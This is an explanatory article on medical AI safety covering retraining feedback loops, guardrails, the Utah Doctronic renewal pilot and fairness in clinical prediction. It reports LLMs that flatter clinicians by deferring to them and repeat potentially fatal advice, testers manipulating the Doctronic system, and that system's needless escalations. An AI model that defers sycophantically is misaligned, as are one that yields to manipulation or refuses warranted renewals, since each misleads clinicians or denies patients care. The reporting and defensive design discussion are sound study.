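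The proofs assume one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, so hospitals can't apply them mechanically. The warning about monitoring is still persuasive, because a developer who approves any update with a high AUC would approve the cancer model.

Retraining can make a model's errors worse. Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctor gives comfort care instead of treatment and the patient dies as a result. The false alarm enters the records as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it. The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care stays from Boston, with a mortality of about 10%, and the initial models had a false-positive rate of 20%.

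When doctors always believed the model, its false-positive rate rose with each update, while in one test its AUC stayed roughly flat. The model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, but its cutoff between "will live" and "will die" was in a worse place. A model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the two oldest years when the data was free of this contamination, but did worse when it wasn't. Retraining on only the latest year, which other researchers had recommended as a way to keep up with changes in hospital systems, was among the worst choices because every record from that year might be contaminated.

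The team calls this a worst-case analysis. A real doctor would reject many false predictions, and a patient wrongly expected to die wouldn't always die for lack of treatment. When the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time, the false-positive rate rose much more slowly.

### Labels that the software has shaped

Outcomes such as death are hard to misrecord, but many labels are clinicians' opinions. A clinician who has seen the AI's output may give a different opinion than she would have alone.

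Suppose the thyroid image reader wrongly flags 100 harmless cysts. An endocrinologist working without it would call 10 of them suspicious, but after seeing the flags, she calls 30 suspicious because of automation bias. The developer then counts 30 agreements, 20 of which the software caused. Retraining the software on these agreements reinforces its mistakes, and testing it on them counts those mistakes as correct. A draft reply that a tired doctor sends unchanged causes the same problem if the developer treats it as an example of good writing.

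Other labels are missing because doctors never do the test that would supply them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nodules are cancerous, and the reader flags 100 nodules, including 40 of the cancers. Doctors biopsy all the flagged nodules and none of the others. The hospital's records now contain 40 confirmed cancers, all of which the reader flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%. A developer that requires 95% sensitivity would release it. If the ten missed cancers share some unusual appearance, retraining won't teach the reader to recognise them, because the training data either leave them out or list them as harmless.

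Human diagnosis has always had this problem. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then affects whom they diagnose. If doctors tend to miss a disease in some group of patients, the studies will include few of those patients, and the next generation of doctors will miss it in them too. Software trained on records of these diagnoses will tend to miss the same patients, and can do so at every hospital that buys it.

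### When the doctor's opinion steers the LLM

A clinician can also mislead an LLM within one conversation, without any retraining. If the doctor in the migraine case types that she is thinking of propranolol and asks for a second opinion, the LLM may just repeat her own opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how often this happens. They took 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine and asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The models saw each case alone, with an expert's list that included the right diagnosis, or with a misleading list. To make the misleading list, the team deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. They told the models to do their own analysis and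 not to mimic the clinician, and ran every case 20 times in each condition.

They tested 21 configurations of eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Newer versions have since replaced several of them. The configurations differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

Expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant in all 21 configurations. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was significant in 14 of the 21. These averages don't show the relative power of good and bad advice, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could improve just by copying it. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

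They also had a simulated doctor argue with the models, defending the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one and a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

| Model | Change in right diagnoses listed after misleading input (points) | Moved to the right diagnosis when the doctor argued for it | Gave up the right diagnosis when the doctor argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
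| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | −11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | −3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | about 27% | about 6% |

GPT-4o deferred to doctors whether they were right or wrong, so its agreement was almost no indication that they were right. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected about three out of four valid corrections. A hospital may want software that accepts clinicians' feedback and also catches their mistakes, but these two goals conflicted in most of these models.

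The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated each misleading next step by the harm it could do, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 27 such steps, where a single step would change a model's figure by almost four points, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be explained by the small set.

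These inputs were short, polished and scripted. A smaller test, of GPT-4o alone, used what 28 real clinicians had written about six other cases. The share of GPT-4o's answers with at least three diagnoses from the clinician's list rose from 8% to 79% when the model was given that list. Nobody measured what doctors then did with the answers. A doctor could take the LLM's agreement as independent support and become surer of a mistake. If she then enters the diagnosis in the chart, it may become a training label that seems to have two independent sources when both trace back to her.

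One fix was to put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's input. In the three models tested, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input. But it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.

The other fix was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. That comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32% counts any step that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a doctor who asks once sees only one run. The filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps, and running a model 20 times costs about 20 times as much.

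### What the remedies cost

The most reliable way to learn what patients' risk would be without the alert is to withhold the alert for some of them. A hospital can run a new model silently, as Tufts did, pause an existing one, or withhold its output from randomly chosen patients or clinicians. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials that randomise clinicians, because these measure whether patients do better, not just whether the predictions are accurate.

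Withholding alerts to create a comparison group puts those patients at greater risk. If the hospital in the first example withholds alerts from 100 of its 1,000 patients, it can expect 30 of them to deteriorate instead of 12. The resulting estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is barely precise enough to show that the risk is above the 20% threshold. Withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once people know they help.

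Using patients who happened to go untreated avoids this problem but biases the result, because clinicians choose whom to treat and those left untreated are probably less ill. The usual analysis of a randomised trial tests the model only on the control group, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes also using the treated patients, reweighted to resemble patients who had no treatment. A trial could then need fewer untreated patients, though it would still need some.

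A hospital that won't randomise can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Someone with a predicted risk of 21% gets the extra care and someone with 19% doesn't, although they are almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes suggests what the care achieved. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this idea to models that change as they learn from new patients. The comparison provides little information about patients far from the threshold, and it fails if staff can influence who crosses it, as a worried nurse might by remeasuring a patient's pulse until the score goes up.

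When labels are opinions, the developer can ask clinicians who haven't seen the AI's output to relabel a random sample of cases. The sample has to include cases the software didn't flag, which makes relabelling a lot of work. In the thyroid example, the 900 unflagged nodules include ten cancers, so reviewers would have to examine about 90 scans to find one, and even then they might not recognise it. A biopsy would settle the question, but few patients would agree to one just to improve the software. Relabelling also can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

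The remaining approach is to account for treatment in the retraining data. Vaid and colleagues separately tested adding a field that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction and dropping the patients for whom they had. In the first simulation, both methods helped, but neither fully restored specificity. In the second, neither made a noticeable difference when clinicians acted often and successfully. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best. But a model that never learns from flagged patients can't detect a real fall in their risk, such as one caused by a better drug.

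A more ambitious model would predict two risks for each patient, such as 30% without treatment and 12% with it, and base the alert on the first. This requires accurate records of who received treatment and why. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls on hospitals to start tracking the patients whose care a prediction has affected. A log of alerts and orders would be a start, but it would also include patients whose doctor had already decided to give antibiotics before the alert.

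## How hard limits are built into medical AI

A hard limit does not depend on learning. If a clinic's software blocks propranolol prescriptions for anyone with recorded asthma, it does so from the first day onward, whatever the LLM has learned from doctors' edits. Developers therefore rely on hard limits most when software acts before a clinician has reviewed the decision, as in insulin dosing and Utah's experiment with prescription renewals.

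### Six layers around an insulin dose

Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too little damages the body over years, and too much can kill within hours. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a consultant physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

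A simplified, hypothetical system of this kind could have six layers of limits, with blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

- Permitted uses: it advises adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin once a day, and nobody else.
- Permitted actions: it may raise or lower that one dose, but it can't start or stop a drug.
- Checks on inputs: it needs readings from three mornings in a row, and it rejects any reading that is impossible for a living patient.
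- Numerical caps: it may raise the dose by at most 2 units every three days, and never above 40 units a day.
- Mandatory escalation: a reading below 70 or above 350 goes straight to the clinician and blocks any further increase.
- A stop control: the patient, the clinician or the maker can switch the advice off, and the patient returns to the last dose a clinician approved.

Each layer relies on the ones before it. The clinician set the 40-unit cap for a particular adult, so it does not protect a child who gets past the first layer.

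An automated insulin pump needs the same layers but works much faster. A sensor under the skin sends a reading about every five minutes and the pump adjusts the flow by itself, so nobody reviews individual doses. Its stop control is also harder to design because people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin of their own, and a pump that switched off could endanger them within hours. Pumps that lose the sensor signal therefore typically go back to a fixed rate that the user or clinician set in advance.

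### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

Suppose an LLM talks to the patient and works out her dose. The developer could write "never advise more than 40 units" in its prompt, and the LLM would nearly always comply. But its answer also depends on what the patient types, such as a claim that her doctor raised the maximum to 60 yesterday. Lopez and colleagues found that some LLMs gave up a correct diagnosis almost every time a simulated doctor argued against it, so an argument can change the answer an LLM would otherwise give.

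To enforce the limit outside the model, the developer has the LLM put its proposed dose in a separate field, and a short program blocks any dose above 40 units. The program never reads the conversation, so nothing the patient types can change the check, and the developer can confirm in a minute that 40 passes and 41 fails. For this to work, the field must be the only way a dose can reach the patient. If the LLM can also chat freely, it may write "take 46 units" in an ordinary message, which the program doesn't check.

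Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* that a constraint can guide an AI system, enforce a boundary, or help verify the output. A prompt is good for guiding the system, but a dose cap has to be enforced.

Some developers use a second LLM to check the first. This can catch problems that no numerical rule covers, such as a patient who seems confused about which tablet she takes. But it is not a hard limit, because the second LLM's verdict is a judgement and can be wrong. If the patient has said something untrue, both LLMs receive the same untrue statement.

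Hospitals that use many AI tools would have to manage many sets of limits. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose putting them all in a harness, a single layer of software between the models and the patient. Developers would register each tool with a card that lists its intended patients, inputs, units, exclusions and known failures, and the harness would block unregistered tools and any use outside a tool's card. In their osteoporosis example, one tool estimates bone density from routine CT scans, and the harness blocks it when the scanner settings fall outside the range on which it was validated. Another tool may suggest a class of drug but can't place an order. An LLM can propose the next step, which goes ahead only if the harness allows it.

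The harness would also check the handover between tools. Two accurate tools can be dangerous together if, say, one reports blood sugar in mg/dL and the other reads the number as mmol/L, making the level appear 18 times too high. Limits within each tool could easily miss this error.

No measurements support the proposal yet. Xu, Bao and colleagues say that the nine osteoporosis tools are a specification, not a set of validated products, and that no harness can make an unvalidated model safe. They want hospitals to run the harness silently first and record which guardrails would have fired.

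### When the cap holds and the patient is still harmed

Suppose the patient's test strips have spoiled in the heat, so her meter reads 60 mg/dL too high. Her true morning level is a healthy 110, but the meter shows 170. The clinician has set a target of 120 or less, and each extra 2 units of insulin lowers her level by 10. The system raises the dose every three days until the readings reach the target:

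| | At the start | After five increases |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dose | 20 units | 30 units |
| Meter reading | 170 | 120 |
| True blood sugar | 110 | 60 |

After about two weeks, she wakes each morning with a blood sugar of 60, low enough to make her shaky and confused, and the system records that she has reached her target. The system never raised the dose by more than 2 units or came near the cap of 40. The input check passed every reading because each was plausible. The escalation rule didn't help, since the meter would show less than 70 only if her true level were below 10, and she would be unconscious long before that.

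A cap of 24 units would have stopped the increases while her true level was still 90, but it would also undertreat anyone who needs 35 units. A better defence is information that doesn't depend on the meter. The system could ask whether she feels shaky in the mornings, and escalate if her answer conflicts with the readings.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried to apply this kind of protection to a whole clinical task. A 2024 law created an office that can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. Under one waiver, the health company Doctronic runs a system that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

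The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state has published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It lists 192 drugs by name, including propranolol, and the AI may renew an existing prescription for any of them for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

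The patient must prove her identity through an outside service and photograph the label or bottle. The software matches the names and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health, and decides whether to renew. It must escalate cases that are complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

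The drug list is a limit outside the model, so it can hold even if someone manipulates the model. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office says that the pilot's guardrails make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. If those stops work, a drug seeker who deceives the AI still won't get an opioid.

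The contract calls for human review to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards, and then they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, described the first phase as covering the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract lists nine classes, so if those are the classes meant, physicians would have to check 2,250 prescriptions in that phase. The difference matters because the first 250 patients might include very few who take a blood thinner.

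### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They had learned about the pilot only after it went live. In their view, every refill is a clinical decision because somebody has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep getting refills without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

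The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already meeting the standard of care. It invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals, and reminded members that their role is advisory. Physician approval addressed concerns about the renewals being issued at the time, but it couldn't settle the board's objection to the pilot's plan to eventually renew prescriptions without prior approval.

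The state took the criticism about missing records more seriously. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but according to the memorandum it doesn't reliably show other information, such as kidney tests, blood pressure, drug reactions, new diagnoses or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

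The office could have made access to the patient's health record, or a free telehealth visit, a hard condition of renewal. Instead, it recommended requiring Doctronic only to suggest these options and record why a patient declines. The office reasoned that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a hard condition might shut out the people the pilot could help most. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has.

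That is a reasonable case for access, but Doctronic's AI could still miss the migraine patient's asthma. If the asthma is recorded only in a hospital letter, the AI will detect it only if she mentions it or her prescriptions include an inhaler.

In the memorandum, the office also proposed tighter limits on drugs already on the list. It recommended removing flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm. Before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. The first refill of these drugs would last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, the office wanted a recent blood test on file, which seems to conflict with its statement that the list excludes drugs needing routine tests.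 The company and several outside experts had reviewed the list before launch but had not anticipated all of these concerns.

Reports differ on what comes next. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, said the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five people on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor. But about seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one and that the state had set up a working group with the medical board. The article described the next phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the contract's review of every case.

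The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug, stronger requirements on health records and an ongoing independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. The 12-month contract ends in late October 2026 unless the state extends it.

### What 1,000 requests would look like

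The state has released results from the first five months as percentages, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. For every 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal (720) | 655 | 65: wanted more information |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87: thought it overly cautious |

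Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI proposed. If the AI had approved all 1,000 cases, they would have agreed with 742 (74%), assuming they would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought it had needlessly escalated.

The table is less reassuring when read from the physicians' decisions. They thought 258 requests needed more than a renewal, and the AI had escalated 193 of them (75%). Without prior review, the other 65 would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

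Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed those 65 and usually thought the first had been too careful. In 97% of proposed renewals, at least one of the two approved, leaving about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither approved. But the second physician seems to have reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so this check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the renewals were safe. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention that she had fainted, the AI and the physician would both approve the drug without knowing about it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, which is why the independent evaluation matters.

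The state's slides also report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, but that may not be a high standard for refills. In its own memorandum, the office describes covering clinicians who approve queues of requests with little review of each patient.

Agreement also doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards. About three months in, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly encouraging, but a patient who falls at home may never connect the fall with a refill. The sample is also small. Even if none of 250 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 12 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million renewals a year, that upper limit would mean about 12,000 cases of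 serious harm.

### What guardrails block by mistake

The Utah results are a rare public measurement of a medical AI guardrail in live use, and physicians thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary. A needless escalation takes up a doctor's time, and some patients will give up on the renewal and go without their tablets. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed, so refusing a renewal isn't necessarily the safe choice.

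Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomes the caution for now and says it is in no rush to reduce it. A looser setting would probably approve some cases that need a physician's review along with those that don't. If it approved half of the 87 needless escalations and a tenth of the 193 justified ones, about 44 patients would get their tablets sooner, and 19 would get them without the review that a physician thought they needed.

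Guardrails on LLM output have the same drawback of blocking useful content. The majority filter that Lopez and colleagues tested discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps along with dangerous ones.

As with the sepsis alerts, false blocks can outnumber correct ones when the danger is rare. If 50 of a clinic's 10,000 LLM drafts are dangerous, a filter that blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest stops 45 dangerous drafts and 199 harmless ones. If the clinic then lets staff release a blocked draft with one click, the filter works as a warning rather than a hard limit.

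### How the limits widen

Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The law professor Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the current drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Utah has since approved a second AI company, and in its slides the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

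Under the contract, the office's director can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, without a new agreement. This speed is useful when the office wants to tighten a limit, as it did for the blood thinners, but the office could use the same clause to loosen one.

Each expansion may be sensible, but evidence about one group of drugs may not apply to the next. Physicians' agreement on blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that an AI can safely renew an injection. Becker's Hospital Review described a version of phase one that would address this, because a physician would check the first 250 prescriptions in every new class before they go out. But the contract counts patients across the whole system, so as written, a class added after the first 250 patients could skip that stage.

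## How ethical objectives are built into training and decision rules

A hard limit such as a dose cap works only where developers can say in advance what must never happen. Many ethical questions in medicine instead involve trade-offs, such as how many healthy people a hospital should scan to find one more cancer. Developers answer such questions whenever they choose what a model predicts and how high a risk triggers an alert, often without noticing that these choices are ethical.

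### Choosing what to predict

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

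The software did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The cause was the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The manufacturer wanted to identify health needs but trained the model to predict the next year's medical costs. Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

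A calibration check on costs would not have revealed the problem. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the model was working as its makers had trained it to.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

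| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a manager trying to save money could defend predicting cost. The right label depends on the programme's purpose, which cannot be inferred from accuracy figures.

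The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It and the researchers then tried a new label that combined health with cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that a better objective can make a medical model more reliable, because the effect was large and the product was in wide use. But the result was calculated from past records. The manufacturer still had to put the change into the product, and nobody had measured whether patients got better care.

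The study also tested how far doctors corrected the software's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest among them would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias, and even that correction could be due to chance (P = 0.83 in the study's test). Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the doctors may not be fully responsible.

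### What an alert threshold implies

Once a model estimates risk, somebody has to decide how much risk justifies acting. Suppose that acting on a true case does an amount of good $B$, acting on a false alarm does an amount of harm $H$, and the patient's risk is $p$. Acting is worthwhile if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$. At the threshold $p_t$ the two are equal, which gives:

$$\frac{B}{H}=\frac{1-p_t}{p_t}$$

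A hospital that acts at a 10% risk threshold treats one missed case as nine times as bad as one false alarm, because 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* states the same ratio the other way round, valuing a false positive at one-ninth of a true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives an example of a patient's threshold, in which a man would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

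The same reasoning gives a score for a whole system, called net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ the number of false positives and $n$ the number of patients. In the Tufts data, the sepsis model produced about 20 true alerts and 120 false ones per 1,000 hospitalisations. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alerts are worth $20-120/9$, the same as finding about 7 cases with no false alarms. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the same software used on the same patients is worth $20-120/4$, or −10, and the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

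Hospitals often choose a threshold in other ways, such as aiming to catch 60% of cases, as Wong and colleagues did. That choice also implies a ratio of harms, but nobody has to state or defend it. Nobody can work out the ratio from an Epic score threshold of 25 either, because the score isn't a percentage.

Developers usually apply the threshold only after training. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, propose including it in training. Ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities across the whole scale, even for distinguishing a 60% risk from a 70% risk when a doctor would act on both. Net benefit depends only on which side of the threshold each patient's predicted risk falls. It therefore changes in jumps, but the usual training methods need a quantity that changes gradually, so the team uses a smoothed version. The drawback is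 that the value judgement becomes part of the model, so a hospital that prefers to act at 20% can't assume that a model trained for 10% will suit it.

### Equal detection across groups

Many people would also want a model to find disease equally well in different groups of patients. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, define this aim, known as equal opportunity, as equal true positive rates:

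$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)$$

$Y=1$ means the patient has the disease, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model flags the patient, and $G$ is the patient's group. A stricter aim, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates across groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. The model flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, and its risk estimates are well calibrated in both groups. It finds 80 of the sick patients in A but only 60 in B. The hospital can close the gap by lowering the threshold for B or by raising it for A:

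| | Sick patients found, A | Sick patients found, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Net benefit, as cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 80 | 60 | 200 | 200 | 96 |
| Lower B's threshold | 80 | 80 | 200 | 420 | 91 |
| Raise A's threshold | 60 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 87 |

Both changes satisfy the formula exactly. Lowering B's threshold finds 20 more sick people but sends 220 more healthy people for tests they don't need. Raising A's threshold spares 100 healthy people in A unnecessary tests, but it misses 20 more sick people there and helps no one in B. If a developer reports only that the gap has closed, readers can't tell which change the developer made.

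Both changes also reduce net benefit when a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms. At that ratio, flagging patients whose risk is just below 10% does more harm than good, and so does ignoring patients whose risk is just above it. A hospital that wants equal detection must therefore accept a lower net benefit or argue that the measure leaves out something important, such as the harm of giving one group worse care yet again. It would avoid this choice if better data on group B helped the model distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in that group.

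*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests calculating net benefit separately for each group, before and after a model is introduced, and trying to raise the lowest figure. If the hospital can treat everyone it flags, it can use whichever model works best in each group without making any group worse off. The groups' interests conflict when there aren't enough places. The hospital in the example flags 540 patients. If it has room for only 420, it could reduce the number flagged to 420 by raising group A's threshold alone, which would find 60 sick patients in each group. Raising both thresholds to the same level would find at least as many sick patients in total, but probably fewer in group B. The paper recommends plotting the options that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other, so that the people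 responsible can see the trade-offs.

### What fairness penalties cost

Another approach is to put fairness into the training. Pfohl and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\big]+\lambda R$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, averaged over patients. $R$ measures how far the model departs from the chosen kind of fairness, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that departure gets. When $\lambda$ is zero, training minimizes only the prediction error.

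Researchers tested neural networks on three US databases: about 200,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 26,000 in intensive care in Boston, and 8 million from insurance claims. For 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, they applied six kinds of unfairness penalty at ten strengths. The penalties usually reduced the kind of unfairness they targeted, but almost always made predictions worse within groups. In one test, a penalty nearly erased the differences between age groups in predicted readmission, but the model's AUC fell sharply in every age group.

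Sometimes the penalty failed even to reduce the gap it targeted. When the team tried to equalise readmission predictions for men and women who returned to hospital, the measured gap grew from 0.0056 with no penalty to 0.0069 with the strongest penalty.

Without a penalty, the model's AUC for readmission at Stanford was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients. A penalty adds no new information about Black patients, so the easiest way to narrow a gap may be to predict less well for everyone else.

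Later work supports this. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Pfohl and others that compared training with fairness penalties to ordinary training followed by threshold adjustment. The penalties typically produced no greater net benefit, and the researchers advised developers to adjust thresholds instead. That seems sensible, since a hospital can see how a new threshold affects each group and reverse the change, whereas the effects of a penalty are spread through the whole model.

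This evidence comes from past records, so it can't show whether any of these methods improved patients' health. Equal detection also doesn't correct a flawed label. If the care programme's software had found high-cost patients equally well in both groups, it would still have overlooked sick Black patients whose care cost little.

### An algorithm for ethical dilemmas

Thresholds and penalties each deal with one value at a time. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes a more ambitious attempt, a program called METHAD that advises whether to go ahead with a treatment when ethical principles conflict.

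METHAD uses three of the four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Its developers left out the fourth, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute care fairly.

The user answers up to 20 questions, such as how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life and whether the patient is capable of deciding. The answers feed into a network of 21 nodes, some of which stand for the principles. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. This repeats until the numbers settle. The last node's final value is the advice, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

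To set the weights, the team collected 69 cases from the ethics literature, many with a recommended answer. For the rest, the team's ethicists judged what a hospital ethics committee would probably decide. The program started with random sets of weights, kept those whose answers came closest to the recommended ones, and combined and altered them over many rounds.

METHAD agreed with the textbooks and ethicists on 92% of its training cases and 75% of the cases it had not trained on. That is respectable for a first attempt with so few cases, but a hospital could hardly rely on advice that differs from its ethicists' in one case out of four. Even a program that always recommended treatment would agree some of the time, and agreement measures only how well METHAD imitates these ethicists.

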